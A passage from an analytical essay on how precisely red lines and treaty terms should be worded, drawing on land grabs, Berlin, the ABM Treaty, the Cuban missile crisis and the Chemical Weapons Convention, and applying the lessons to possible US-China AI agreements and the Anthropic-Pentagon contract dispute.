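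To test the theory, Altman collected cases of states taking territory since 1918. He classed attempts to conquer whole countries as brute force, territory handed over under threat as coercion, and seizures of small parts of a country as land grabs, which are faits accomplis. States made gains far more often by land grab than by coercion. Two-thirds of the land grabs targeted a geographical gray area, such as an island between two countries' main territories or a place where the border was ambiguous. Grabs in gray areas were also more likely to succeed without a war.

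Altman counted 36 such seizures of islands between 1918 and his 2018 talk, and only one, Argentina's capture of the Falklands in 1982, led to war. No third country fired a shot to defend any of the victims. But miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*.

The historical record gives less support to the idea that rivals advance step by step. Altman and Miller found only a handful of cases since 1918 in which one state repeatedly took pieces of another's land in peacetime, including Germany in the 1930s and the disputes over the Spratly Islands. Most land grabs were single moves, more like the dash in the example than probing.

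Also, the coding records whether ownership of a place was unclear, not whether a threat was vague. A government can issue an exact warning about a disputed island or a vague one about an undisputed border, so the data are better evidence about unclear rights than about unclear wording.

### The roads and the air corridors to Berlin

Altman's study of the Berlin blockade bears more directly on the question of wording. After the Second World War, the Western powers occupied part of Berlin, deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. They had a written agreement with the Soviet Union on three air corridors into the city but nothing comparable for the roads and railways. In June 1948, Soviet forces closed the land and water routes. They hadn't fired on anyone, and the Western powers would have had to force a convoy through, and perhaps shoot first, to reopen the routes. President Harry Truman decided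 to stay in Berlin before his government had settled whether it would fight for the city.

The airlift reversed the positions. To stop it, Soviet forces would have had to shoot down unarmed aircraft carrying food along routes their government had accepted in writing. The National Interest's *A Berlin Strategy* quotes the State Department's historian as saying that this put the "onus of igniting a conflict" on the aggressor. Soviet fighters and ground guns sometimes fired near the planes, but the flights continued, and Moscow lifted the blockade in May 1949.

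The Soviet Union thus closed the routes that lacked a clear agreement and left open those that had one, as the theory predicts. But the United States was also the only country with nuclear weapons, which may have made Moscow cautious regardless of the agreements. The testing also continued afterward. George and Smoke (1974), in *The Berlin Deadline Crisis, 1958-1959*, describe almost ten years without a major crisis over the city but with recurring Soviet harassment of Western access.

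Altman himself says clearly declared policy is "no panacea". He thinks a tripwire, a small force that an attacker would have to fight, is often better, and cites West Berlin as the precedent. A garrison deters because the attacker can see where resistance will begin.

### The lines that nobody tested

A data set of land grabs leaves out every place that nobody tried to take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 90 land grabs, 60 of them in gray areas. If the world had 200 gray areas and 1,000 places with clear ownership, states grabbed 30 percent of the gray areas and 3 percent of the others, and unclear ownership looks very dangerous. If it had 800 gray areas and 400 clear places, the rate was 7.5 percent for both, and unclear ownership makes no difference. The two-thirds figure is consistent with both cases. The data would also omit any case in which a vague warning deterred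 a rival from trying.

States also seize islands that they expect nobody to fight for, so the rate of one war in 36 grabs is a poor guide to the risk of seizing an island at random. Borders are often ambiguous because two countries both want the land, and in those cases the desire for the land, rather than the ambiguity, may explain the grab. There is also evidence of causes inside the grabbing state. *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means* finds that domestic turbulence makes land grabs more likely, and Altman's book traces many of them to domestic politics, concerns about image and the ambitions of military officers.

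Russia's threats over Western aid to Ukraine pose the opposite problem, since Russia did not punish other states for crossing many of its vague lines. When several Western governments allowed Ukraine to fire their weapons into Russia, The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, wrote that the West was gradually exposing Russia's threats as empty rhetoric. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, noted that some commentators and President Volodymyr Zelensky had concluded that Ukraine's allies could do almost anything without fear of escalation.

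When a rival lets several steps pass without retaliating, a government can have good reason to be more confident that the threat is empty and also more afraid of the next step. Suppose the government starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the rival is bluffing and an 80 percent chance that it will retaliate at one of the next ten steps, each equally likely. The first step carries an 8 percent risk of retaliation. After five steps without retaliation, the chance that the rival is bluffing has risen to 33 percent, but the risk at the sixth step is about 13 percent, because the real line, if there is one, must be at one of the five remaining steps.

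### Choosing how vague to be

A government that wants the margin without the losses needs to know how uncertain its rival is, which depends on the rival's beliefs. The same speech might leave one ministry in Beijing fairly sure of what Washington will tolerate and another with no idea. Underestimating the rival's uncertainty is more dangerous than overestimating it. If Washington aims for a standard deviation of 4.8, where the margin is widest, and Beijing turns out to be twice as uncertain, Beijing has no reason to stop. If Washington aims for 3, the margin is 4.2 units, which is nearly as wide, and it rises to 4.5 if Beijing is twice as uncertain. So a government that chooses to be vague should be less vague than the widest margin would seem to require.

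How much the rival wants to advance also matters. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) criticizes early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb for concentrating too much on where to set a red line, and says that arguments over such lines tend to neglect what the other side wants. In the example, if each unit is worth 3 to the rival instead of 1, the rival has no stopping point once the standard deviation exceeds about 2.7. An exact line would still hold against small advances, because the next unit would gain the rival 3 and lose it 20. Vague lines therefore work best against a rival that doesn't much want what lies beyond them, and two governments that each expect AI to decide their relative power are unlikely to be so indifferent.

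Uncertainty also changes during a crisis. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) describe the opening moves of a crisis as signals of each side's red lines. They find some indication that crises are most likely to escalate in their early stages, because the two sides often don't yet understand each other clearly. The United States and the Soviet Union could learn what the other would tolerate from years of incidents in Berlin. In a first confrontation over an AI project, each government would have to guess the other's limits.

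## Settling who interprets the line when there is no court

When a law is vague, whoever applies it decides what it means. In *Pokora*, a jury with no stake in the railroad made that decision. Between states, each government usually interprets the law for itself, which international lawyers call auto-interpretation, and no government has to accept another's reading.

A legislature that writes a standard gives power to judges. A government that signs one keeps that power, but so does its rival.

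### Rules for others, standards for oneself

States that make a treaty write its terms, have to obey them and usually interpret them too, whereas a legislature that passes a traffic law mostly binds other people. Bodansky argues that this gives every state conflicting motives. It wants a rule insofar as it worries about what others will do, because a rule leaves them less discretion, but a standard insofar as it worries about its own freedom. A treaty normally has one text for everyone, so each government has to decide which worry matters more.

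But if the treaty creates a tribunal, a state loses control over what a standard means, so it should prefer rules, whose meaning it can know before it signs. In the climate talks after Kyoto, for example, the Clinton administration favored a strong compliance system but proposed automatic consequences that would leave the compliance committee no discretion. Human rights and trade law don't fit this pattern, because they combine many standards with outside judges. Bodansky calls this an anomaly and suggests, as a partial explanation, that the states in those systems are more alike and trust their tribunals more.

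The need for consensus favors standards even more among states than in the committees Diver had in mind, because a state that dislikes a treaty can stay out of it, while a minority in parliament can be outvoted. Negotiators sometimes get everyone to accept a rule by making it very weak, but even a weak rule shows who won. A standard lets each government say that its position survived. The parties to the UN climate convention accepted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" because they had not agreed on what it meant. They could never have agreed on a specific formula, such as equal emissions per person.

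Mutual restraint needs rules. Suppose two governments would rather slow down than race, but neither wants to slow down alone. If they promise only "reasonable" restraint, neither can tell whether the other has done its share, so both have a reason to do little. If they specify an amount, each knows what the other must do and can stop holding back if the other doesn't do it. Bodansky gives this as the reason arms control agreements rely on rules.

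The wording that rivals can most easily sign is therefore the worst at sustaining restraint. Bodansky's essay is a preliminary sketch supported by examples, and it does not measure how often each pressure prevails.

### Self-defense before and after 1945

In December 1837, British forces from Canada crossed the Niagara River and seized the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. They killed an American and burned the ship. Secretary of State Daniel Webster later told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted this test but argued that the raid had met it, so the two governments still disagreed about how the standard applied. Ashburton expressed regret that Britain had not apologized sooner, and Webster let the matter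 drop.

Article 51 of the UN Charter of 1945 recognizes a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Bodansky considers this closer to a rule, because outsiders will usually agree on whether an attack has taken place, while a state that claims an overwhelming need is judging its own situation. A drawback is that it reduces a complicated judgment about when force is justified to a single fact. Read literally, it requires a government that expects an attack tomorrow to wait for it.

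Governments still disagree about when the Charter allows self-defense. Some say that its reference to an "inherent" right preserves the *Caroline* test for imminent attacks. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, but the United States maintains that any illegal use of force can justify self-defense. These disagreements are narrower than the one between Webster and Ashburton. A large training run is plainly not an armed attack, so a state that bombed a rival's data center to stop one would have to rely on something like the *Caroline* test, and it would be the first to judge whether the strike was necessary.

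### Why soldiers prefer standards

Military lawyers make a serious case for standards. Bodansky's example is a proposed rule against bombing chemical factories. In most cases the harm from pollution would outweigh the military gain, but a particular factory might be vital to the enemy, or its chemicals might do little harm. Officers would rather apply the general principles of necessity and proportionality, which let a commander consider all the facts. They add that a rule that doesn't fit the situation is especially dangerous in war because mistakes there do so much damage.

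The laws of war rely largely on standards to govern fighting, but they include many exact rules to protect prisoners and the wounded. Under the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, for instance, a captor must advance eight Swiss francs a month to a prisoner below the rank of sergeant and seventy-five to a general. Negotiators could settle such details in advance because prison camps are much alike, but they could not do so for battles, which vary more.

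The officer who weighs military advantage against harm to civilians belongs to one of the armies. Even a court may favour its own side. *Rules and Standards in the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (2008) cites two decisions from the 1970s in which Israel's High Court applied a rule that an occupying army may take property for its own needs. The court accepted that the army needed the land, although Israel used it for settlements. The article argues that the laws of war have been moving from rules towards standards, and raises the possibility that judges, after balancing all the interests, now permit measures they would have banned under the older rules. Although the article does not test this, the possibility is a reason to doubt that more flexible law is always more humane.

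### A phrase the treaty did not define

The United States and the Soviet Union spent much of the Cold War interpreting vague treaty language for themselves. Their 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two small sites for shooting down the other's long-range nuclear missiles, and they cut this to one in 1974. The limits were meant to keep either side from needing more missiles to overwhelm the other's defenses. Defenses against aircraft and shorter-range missiles remained legal, but the treaty banned giving them the ability to counter "strategic ballistic missiles" and testing them "in an ABM mode", so that neither side could turn them into a disguised ABM system. It defined neither term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000).

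American negotiators saw the problem and, seven weeks before the signing, read out their own interpretation, which appears in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). They would consider an interceptor missile "tested in an ABM mode" if a state fired it at a target that flew like a strategic missile, tested it together with ABM equipment at the same test range, or sent it higher than air defense would require. Soviet negotiators knew of this unilateral statement but had not agreed to it.

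The first disputes went fairly well. In 1973 and 1974, American intelligence saw signs that the Soviet Union was using an air-defense radar during missile tests. The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, a body of representatives from both countries that the treaty had created for such questions, and the activity soon stopped. In 1978 the two governments agreed on a definition of testing "in an ABM mode", which was still secret in 2000. In *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*, the American commissioner recorded that a radar was not being tested in an ABM mode merely because a missile passed through its field of view. In a further agreement, the Standing Consultative Commission (1985) barred each side from launching ABM interceptors at a test range while air defenses there were operating. The commission used negotiation to add small rules to a standard, as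 courts do through precedent.

It had less success with the radar at Krasnoyarsk. The treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, but the Soviet Union built a huge one deep inside Siberia. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, a use the 1972 statements exempted for large radars, so what looked like a simple breach of a clear rule depended on the radar's purpose. American satellites could photograph the building but not establish what it was for. The United States accused the Soviet Union of a violation in 1983. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that a review meeting in 1988 broke up over the radar. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation in 1989.

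Meanwhile, the Reagan administration had reinterpreted the treaty in its own favor. The two countries had agreed in 1972 to discuss limits on any future ABM systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. On the traditional reading, they could not develop or test such systems until they had agreed on terms. In 1985 the administration announced that they could develop and test them until they agreed on limits. Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, gives most of the credit for defeating this reading to the U.S. Senate, which objected to a president reinterpreting treaties without its consent. He thinks the Soviet Union would have struggled on its own to hold the United States to the traditional reading. The Senate was the nearest thing to an independent judge, and the Soviet Union had no similar body that Washington could rely on.

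### From a phrase to three numbers

During the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fired short-range missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and the United States wanted better defenses against them. The most advanced project was an army system called THAAD. In 1993 a Pentagon review concluded that testing it would break the ABM Treaty as the government then understood it. American officials had interpreted the treaty themselves and still found against their own program, so self-interpretation had not made the treaty's wording meaningless.

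The treaty left a large gray area. In its internal reviews, the Pentagon looked more closely at any test against a target faster than 2 kilometers per second or at an altitude above 40 kilometers. Modern strategic missiles reached at least 7 kilometers per second, and the treaty did not specify where between those speeds a target became "strategic". In 1972 the two countries had treated the Soviet Union's submarine-launched SS-N-5 as strategic, though its range was only 1,400 kilometers, while by the 1990s China had a regional missile with a range of 3,500 kilometers.

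In November 1993 the United States proposed to count a system as an ABM system only if a state had tested it against a target faster than 5 kilometers per second, about the top speed of the Chinese missile. Russia proposed lowering that threshold to 3 kilometers per second and limiting the interceptor's own speed to 3 as well. THAAD's interceptor reportedly flew at about 2.8, and two designs for the U.S. Navy at between 4 and 4.8, so Russia's interceptor limit would have allowed THAAD but ruled out both Navy designs. The United States also wanted to judge systems only by what they had done in tests, while Russia feared that a system could threaten its missiles without ever having been tested against one.

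In January 1995, with the talks stuck, the United States unilaterally declared that THAAD complied with the treaty, and it first tested the system in April. Within two years, the same government had given opposite answers about whether the weapon complied. Podvig argues that the talks had weakened Russia's position. Without them, Russia might have made a formal complaint, but as a participant in unfinished negotiations, it could only accuse the Americans of "ungentlemanly behavior".

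The parties finally signed two agreements in September 1997. The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) covers slower interceptors, and its *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) covers faster ones.

| Interceptor speed | Limits on the target in tests | Who decides whether the system complies |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 km per second | 5 km per second, range of 3,500 km | Settled in advance: a system within the limits complies |
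| Above 3 km per second | The same, and no interceptors based in space | Each state for itself |

The first agreement created a safe harbor. It kept the 1978 definition, but nobody had to apply it to systems within the limits. The old phrase still applied to faster interceptors, which worried Russia most, and the parties promised to consult each other about any concerns about them. They soon disagreed about that promise too. The Clinton administration said it gave Russia no veto, while some Russian observers said both countries had to agree before the United States could deploy such a system.

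American arms control advocates criticized the agreements for other reasons. An interceptor's performance declines gradually as targets get faster, so one that can hit a target at 5 kilometers per second still has some use at 7. The same difficulty affects any compute threshold. The second agreement also allowed regional defenses that posed no "realistic threat" to the other side's nuclear force. The treaty had banned giving even one such interceptor the ability to stop one strategic missile. Under the new wording, each government could compare entire forces, which would permit much more.

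### What the dispute cost

The numbers never took effect. The Clinton administration did not send the 1997 agreements to the Senate, partly because it feared that the Senate would reject them, according to Woolf and Goldman's *Arms Control after START II* (2001). The lower house of Russia's parliament approved START II in April 2000 on condition that the treaty would not enter into force until the United States approved the 1997 agreements. START II would have cut each country to at most 3,500 long-range nuclear warheads, from the 6,000 allowed under START I. It never entered into force, and the United States left the ABM Treaty on June 13, 2002, according to Woolf's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2006). Russia then announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, according to the Arms Control Association.

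The two governments negotiated for almost four years over numbers that they never adopted, and the dispute held up a separate agreement to remove thousands of warheads. Some members of Congress complained that the Pentagon would "dumb down" its defenses to avoid arguments with Moscow. Podvig thinks that without the talks, the United States would arguably have had more freedom and Russia might have obtained better guarantees.

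The vague phrase was only partly to blame. The Russian parliament also delayed START II because of NATO's expansion and Western air strikes on Iraq and Yugoslavia. President George W. Bush wanted to defend the whole country against missiles, which the ABM Treaty's clearest provisions prohibited, so no definition of "ABM mode" could have kept him in the treaty. But the vagueness did turn an ordinary weapons test into a diplomatic dispute. In the earlier cost comparison, e, the extra cost of a dispute under a standard, would have to include the damage to other agreements as well as the dispute itself.

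### Clear wording or easy detection

It is hard to tell from one treaty whether clearer wording makes states comply. Two larger bodies of evidence address closely related questions, but neither separates the effect of clarity from that of other factors.

*Regime Design Matters*, a 1990s paper by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, compares two sets of international rules against deliberate oil pollution. Tanker crews used to rinse out their tanks at sea and pump the oily water overboard. One set of rules limited how close to land they could do this and how much oil they could release per mile and per voyage. The other required owners to install equipment that made discharges largely unnecessary, such as separate tanks for ballast water. Both gave tanker companies a strong financial reason to cheat, and both applied to the same countries over the same period. Mitchell found much higher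 compliance with the equipment rules. By the early 1990s, more than nine in ten of the tankers required to have the equipment had it, while illegal discharges were still common.

This was a well-designed comparison, because differences between countries or decades cannot explain the result. But it doesn't compare a rule with a standard. The discharge limits were exact numbers, and a captain knew when he was breaking them. Nobody else did, because a crew could empty its tanks at sea at night. Inspectors could check a ship's equipment in port, and the authorities could detain the ship if the equipment was missing. The comparison therefore keeps clarity roughly constant and varies ease of detection. It also varies who has to comply, because an owner installs equipment once but a captain is tempted on every voyage. The comparison is strong evidence that exact limits do little when violations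 are hard to see.

James Morrow's data on the laws of war are broader but separate the causes less well. According to the legal scholar Chilton, they include all wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow divided each war into pairs of enemies, such as the United States and Japan or the United States and Germany in the Second World War. He rated the compliance of each country in a pair on nine issues, including the treatment of prisoners and the protection of civilians.

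*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) finds that enemies complied better with a treaty, and matched each other's conduct more closely, when both had ratified it. Democracies that ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, but ratification made no difference to the behavior of other states. China's signature on an AI agreement might therefore be weak evidence of its intentions, though a treaty that both powers had ratified could still help each hold the other to its terms.

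Compliance also differed between issues. Armies generally obeyed the ban on chemical weapons better than the rules protecting civilians. That fits Schelling's view that "no gas" is an unusually clear limit. But senior commanders also control stocks of gas, and the victims know when an army has used it, whereas a single soldier can kill a civilian with no witnesses. Morrow's *Order within Anarchy* links the differences between issues to the scope for individual violations, and also lists "a lack of clarity about what restraint means" among the obstacles to protecting prisoners. Issues with the clearest limits also tend to be the easiest to monitor and control, so we can't tell from this comparison how much clarity contributes.

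The treatment of prisoners in the Second World War provides a rough check. Germany had ratified the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war. About 4% of its British and American prisoners died, compared with more than half of its roughly 5.7 million Soviet prisoners. The Soviet Union had not joined the convention, and Nazi leaders regarded its people as racially inferior. The convention's wording cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in both cases.

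A better test would change the wording of a limit while keeping the inspectors, the parties and the incentive to cheat the same. Neither Mitchell nor Morrow had such a case. Their findings still suggest that governments should ask whether they could detect a violation before they spend years defining one exactly.

### "All lawful purposes"

Self-interpretation can also be a problem inside a country with courts. In February 2026 the U.S. Defense Department and Anthropic were negotiating over how the military could use Claude, the first AI model integrated into the military's most sensitive work. Anthropic wanted to explicitly rule out two uses, mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, while the department insisted on permission for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* describes the positions as of late that month.

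Defense officials said they had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or quickly deploying autonomous weapons. They mainly objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI for national security, especially during a technological race with China. They also worried that Anthropic might question a use of its model at a critical moment, which the company denied it would do. The department's position has some democratic appeal, since voters can remove a government but not a supplier's executives.

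Anthropic rejected the phrase because it didn't include the company's specific restrictions. "Lawful" is a standard that the department's own lawyers apply first, often in secret. For example, American agencies have bought people's phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant and considered this legal. The department's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department wrote that directive and can change it. A contract that named the forbidden uses would still forbid them if the law or the department's policy changed.

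Bodansky's argument predicts this disagreement fairly well. The department, whose own conduct was at stake, wanted a standard it would interpret itself. Anthropic, which was worried about someone else's conduct, wanted something closer to a rule. But "mass surveillance" is not a very bright line. Someone has to decide how many people an agency can watch before the term applies, and if Anthropic decided, it would have the discretion the department wanted to keep.

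Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told staff that he shared Anthropic's limits but still hoped for a deal. He proposed a contract that would exclude uses that were "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. OpenAI also wanted to keep its models in the cloud, away from the weapons, and to have researchers with security clearances track their use. The proposal therefore addressed how to detect violations as well as how to word the limits. Axios reported that these measures could meet the same resistance, because the department might see them as too much private influence over government work.

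The companies had bargaining power only while the department needed them. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted "all lawful purposes", and the department was planning to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A supplier can sue over a contract, and Congress can change what is lawful, but rival states have no equivalent court or legislature above them. However, a state also can't replace its rival with a more agreeable one.

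### What a commission can do without a judge

Two states that refuse to accept a court can still create a commission in which their experts meet regularly, exchange information and work out what the words mean. The commission set up under START I settled one dispute over what the treaty covered. In 1995 Russia launched a satellite on a converted nuclear missile without giving the notice or allowing the inspections that the treaty required for missiles of that type. Russia said the rocket was now a space launcher and so exempt, while the United States said it was still a variant of a restricted missile. The commission agreed that a limited number of these rockets could leave the factory without the usual imaging, provided that inspectors measured and opened them. A final agreement in November 1997 covered any later rockets.

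This worked because the question was narrow, an inspector could answer it by looking, and both governments wanted the treaty to survive. A commission in which each side has a veto can clarify a standard only when both sides want it clarified, as the ABM commission showed when one government lost interest. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that the commission was particularly active under President Carter, but that its role was heavily downplayed during Reagan's first term. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988* records that the American delegation to the 1988 review had instructions to keep the conference to a week at most and to state unilaterally that Soviet violations called the treaty into question.

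States can go further and let an outside expert decide technical questions. India and Pakistan did this in the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides the rivers they share. When Pakistan objected to India's Baglihar dam, the World Bank appointed a Swiss engineer, Raymond Lafitte. In 2007 he approved most of the design but told India to lower the dam's height and reduce its storage. Both nuclear-armed rivals accepted his decision. But the expert's authority depended on the treaty, and India suspended its participation in April 2025 after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir.

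An expert panel on AI could probably determine how many operations a training run used, or whether a model passed a test both governments had chosen beforehand. It would have much more trouble deciding whether the model "endangers the other's security", because that depends partly on what its owner plans to do with it. Negotiators could help by basing the standard on technical questions as far as possible. Even then, the panel would need access to computers and code that both governments guard closely.

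It would also have to work quickly. The dispute over the Russian rocket took about two years to settle, and the training run in the earlier example took 100 days. If US-China talks on AI ever produce a commission, the two governments would have to decide what happens while it deliberates. The model may be finished before the experts reach an answer unless the accused government pauses the project, and the accuser may act on its own interpretation first unless it promises to wait.

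## Combining a rule and a standard in one red line

A government that draws a red line can define the trigger exactly or leave it open, and it has the same choice for the consequence. It can also combine a rule and a standard in the trigger, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, so that each covers some cases the other misses.

### Four ways to word a threat

During the Berlin crises, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told John McCloy, chairman of the Council on Foreign Relations, that if the United States deployed one division in Germany, "we will respond with two divisions". *Threading the Needle* (2025) quotes the warning, which began with an exact trigger and consequence but ended with Khrushchev talking of 150 to 200 divisions, or as many as he needed.

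In a statement about Cuba on September 4, 1962, President John F. Kennedy listed what he would not accept there, including offensive ground-to-ground missiles, but left the consequence open, saying only that if they appeared "the gravest issues would arise". Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine came close to the reverse. It specified that Russia might use nuclear weapons, but left Moscow to judge when a conventional attack had put the state's existence in jeopardy. Obama's warning to Syria was vague about both the trigger and the consequence.

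An exact consequence gives a government the least freedom after a violation. Altman and Powers, in *When Redlines Fail*, note that a rival can ignore a red line, and the United States must then carry out its threat or look weak. An exact trigger adds to this pressure because everyone can see that the rival has crossed the line. With an open consequence, the government still has to respond, but it can choose how. An open trigger lets it deny that the rival crossed the line, though a rival can exploit the same ambiguity, as Altman found with land grabs.

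The earlier example of the advancing rival lets us compare how well the four designs deter. The rival gains 1 for each unit it advances and loses 20 if it passes the response point T. Suppose that when the consequence is open, the rival expects a 30 percent chance of losing 20, a 50 percent chance of losing 5 and a 20 percent chance of losing nothing, for an average loss of 8.5. When the trigger is open, its guess about T has a standard deviation of 2.

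| Trigger | Consequence | Stops short of T by | Chance of having crossed anyway | A dash pays if it gains more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Exact | Open | 0 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Open | Exact | 3.3 | 5% | 15.7 |
| Open | Open | 2.1 | 15% | 5.2 |

If the trigger is exact, an open consequence doesn't change where the rival stops, because every step short of T is safe and the next one would gain it 1 and lose it 8.5 on average. But the open consequence does make a dash more tempting. Leaving both parts open is the worst choice here, because the rival comes closer, crosses by mistake three times as often and needs a much smaller gain to make a dash worthwhile. It also has no reason to stop at all once its standard deviation exceeds about 3.4, compared with about 8 when the consequence is exact.

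The table's figures for an exact threat apply only if the rival fully believes it. If the rival sees only a 40 percent chance that the other state will impose the loss of 20, the average loss is 8, and the open threat deters a dash slightly better. In this example, a government should name the punishment only if its rival would put the chance of it being imposed above 42.5 percent. A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed state's data center might not meet that test.

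### Eleven red lines over Cuba

Altman also studied the eleven red lines of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. He used process tracing, checking step by step whether events unfolded as a theory predicts. His evidence included recordings of Kennedy's meetings, Soviet diplomatic cables and records of the Soviet leadership's discussions. He found that governments often combined a clear demand with a vague threat, as Kennedy had in September.

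When a government pairs a clear demand with a vague threat, the rival knows what to avoid, and the government can wait to choose a punishment until it knows the circumstances. When American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba that October, Kennedy's advisers argued for days over a blockade, air strikes and an invasion. His September statement had not committed him to any of them. Altman limits his case for clear demands to lines that are not already obvious. A line as conspicuous as "no gas" may need no announcement.

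Kennedy's demand was still open to argument. Moscow insisted that its weapons in Cuba were defensive, and after Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, the two governments argued for weeks over whether Soviet Il-28 bombers had to go too. Kennedy's demand had also named organized Soviet combat forces. About 41,000 Soviet troops reached Cuba, and according to Altman, most of them later left more because Moscow's relations with Fidel Castro soured than because of American threats.

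Altman's other main finding is that a government can still have credibility after it leaves a violation unpunished, though many people assume otherwise. He argues that for a short time after crossing a line, the violator fears retaliation, and the other government can trade its restraint for a concession. He calls this period a "window of credibility". A vague threat may help, because a government that has promised a particular attack by a particular date has less to bargain with.

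One crisis is weak evidence for general advice, and its eleven red lines are not independent tests because they involved the same few leaders during the same few months. The September warning also came after Khrushchev had decided to send the missiles, so its failure to keep them out shows little about its wording. Skill may also have contributed less to the outcome than Americans once believed. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, writes that historians, who once described the crisis as an American victory, now describe it as a dangerous draw reached through miscalculation, last-minute compromise and good luck.

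Altman cites broader figures on threats of economic sanctions between 1971 and 2000. Of these threats, 74 percent made a specific demand and 47 percent specified the consequence, and those with specific demands succeeded more often. Between 27 and 53 percent must therefore have combined a specific demand with an unspecific consequence.

Altman calls these figures only suggestive, and the higher success rate of specific threats may have nothing to do with wording. Suppose, with invented numbers, that small demands succeed 60 percent of the time and large ones 20 percent, regardless of wording. If 54 of the 74 specific threats involve small demands, but only six of the 26 vague ones do, specific threats will succeed 49 percent of the time and vague ones 29 percent. Governments may well find it easier to be specific when they ask for less.

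### A general ban with lists attached

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a rule and a standard more fully than most treaties. Its central ban is a standard. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. A chemical of any origin is "toxic" if its action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals.

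Chlorine at a waterworks is therefore lawful, and the same chlorine in an artillery shell is a chemical weapon. The quantity test lets inspectors infer purpose from something they can measure. A laboratory that tests gas masks needs only a few grams of nerve agent, so inspectors would find it hard to believe that a laboratory holding several tonnes had them for that purpose.

No inspectorate could monitor every substance that might kill someone, so the treaty has three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers the most toxic chemicals that states have made as weapons, along with their key ingredients. Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment* explains that listing a chemical makes it subject to declaration and inspection, with especially strict requirements for Schedule 1. But the ban is not limited to listed chemicals. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1*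 (2019) states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

A factory can thus handle a listed chemical lawfully, and a state can break the treaty with an unlisted one. Inspectors use the lists to decide where to look, while the general ban defines what counts as a violation. This limits the harm from errors in the lists. If a schedule covers a harmless product, its maker has to fill in forms and receive visits, and if it misses a poison, using that poison on people is still illegal.

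### Poisons that the lists had missed

In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed. The agent was not on the schedules, but the general ban already covered it, so Britain could accuse Russia of a violation within days of the attack.

Adding the Novichoks to Schedule 1 raised the familiar problem of how broadly to draft a rule. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, describes two competing proposals. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands wanted to list two whole families of molecules. Each molecule has four places where a chain of up to ten carbon atoms can attach. Leaving out ring-shaped chains, there are 880 options for each of two places and 386,760 combinations for the other two,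 so the proposal covered about

880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10¹¹

possible structures. Russia objected that some might not be very toxic. For the same families, it proposed chains of only one or two carbon atoms, which came to seven structures in all.

The member states adopted the broad families, along with other chemicals that Russia had proposed, in November 2019, and the change took effect on June 7, 2020. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a new Novichok. It combined features of two of the newly listed groups but belonged to neither, so it fell outside a list that covered hundreds of billions of molecules. Kelle concludes that no list can ever be complete, and that the schedules are useful for verification but cannot cover the whole threat.

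A harder test of the general ban came in February 2026, when five European governments announced that samples from Navalny, who had died in a Russian prison two years earlier, contained epibatidine, a poison found in South American frogs. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) called this a Russian breach of the Convention. Schedule 1 does not list epibatidine; the only toxins of natural origin it names are saxitoxin and ricin. Russia denied the accusation and argued that epibatidine falls outside the treaty, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. That argument is hard to reconcile with the treaty's definition, which includes any chemical that can kill through its action on life processes.

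So the standard covered all three poisons, but no one with accepted authority applied it. After the 2020 attack, Britain and 44 other states formally put questions to Russia, which sent back many documents that didn't answer them. The treaty also allows surprise "challenge" inspections, but nobody asked for one. TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025) reports that Russia's representative has since argued that the OPCW has no right even to identify who used a chemical weapon. Western governments expelled about 150 Russian diplomats after Salisbury and later imposed sanctions. Judging by its *Russia’s Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, does not consider such penalties meaningful.

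### Updating a list without reopening the treaty

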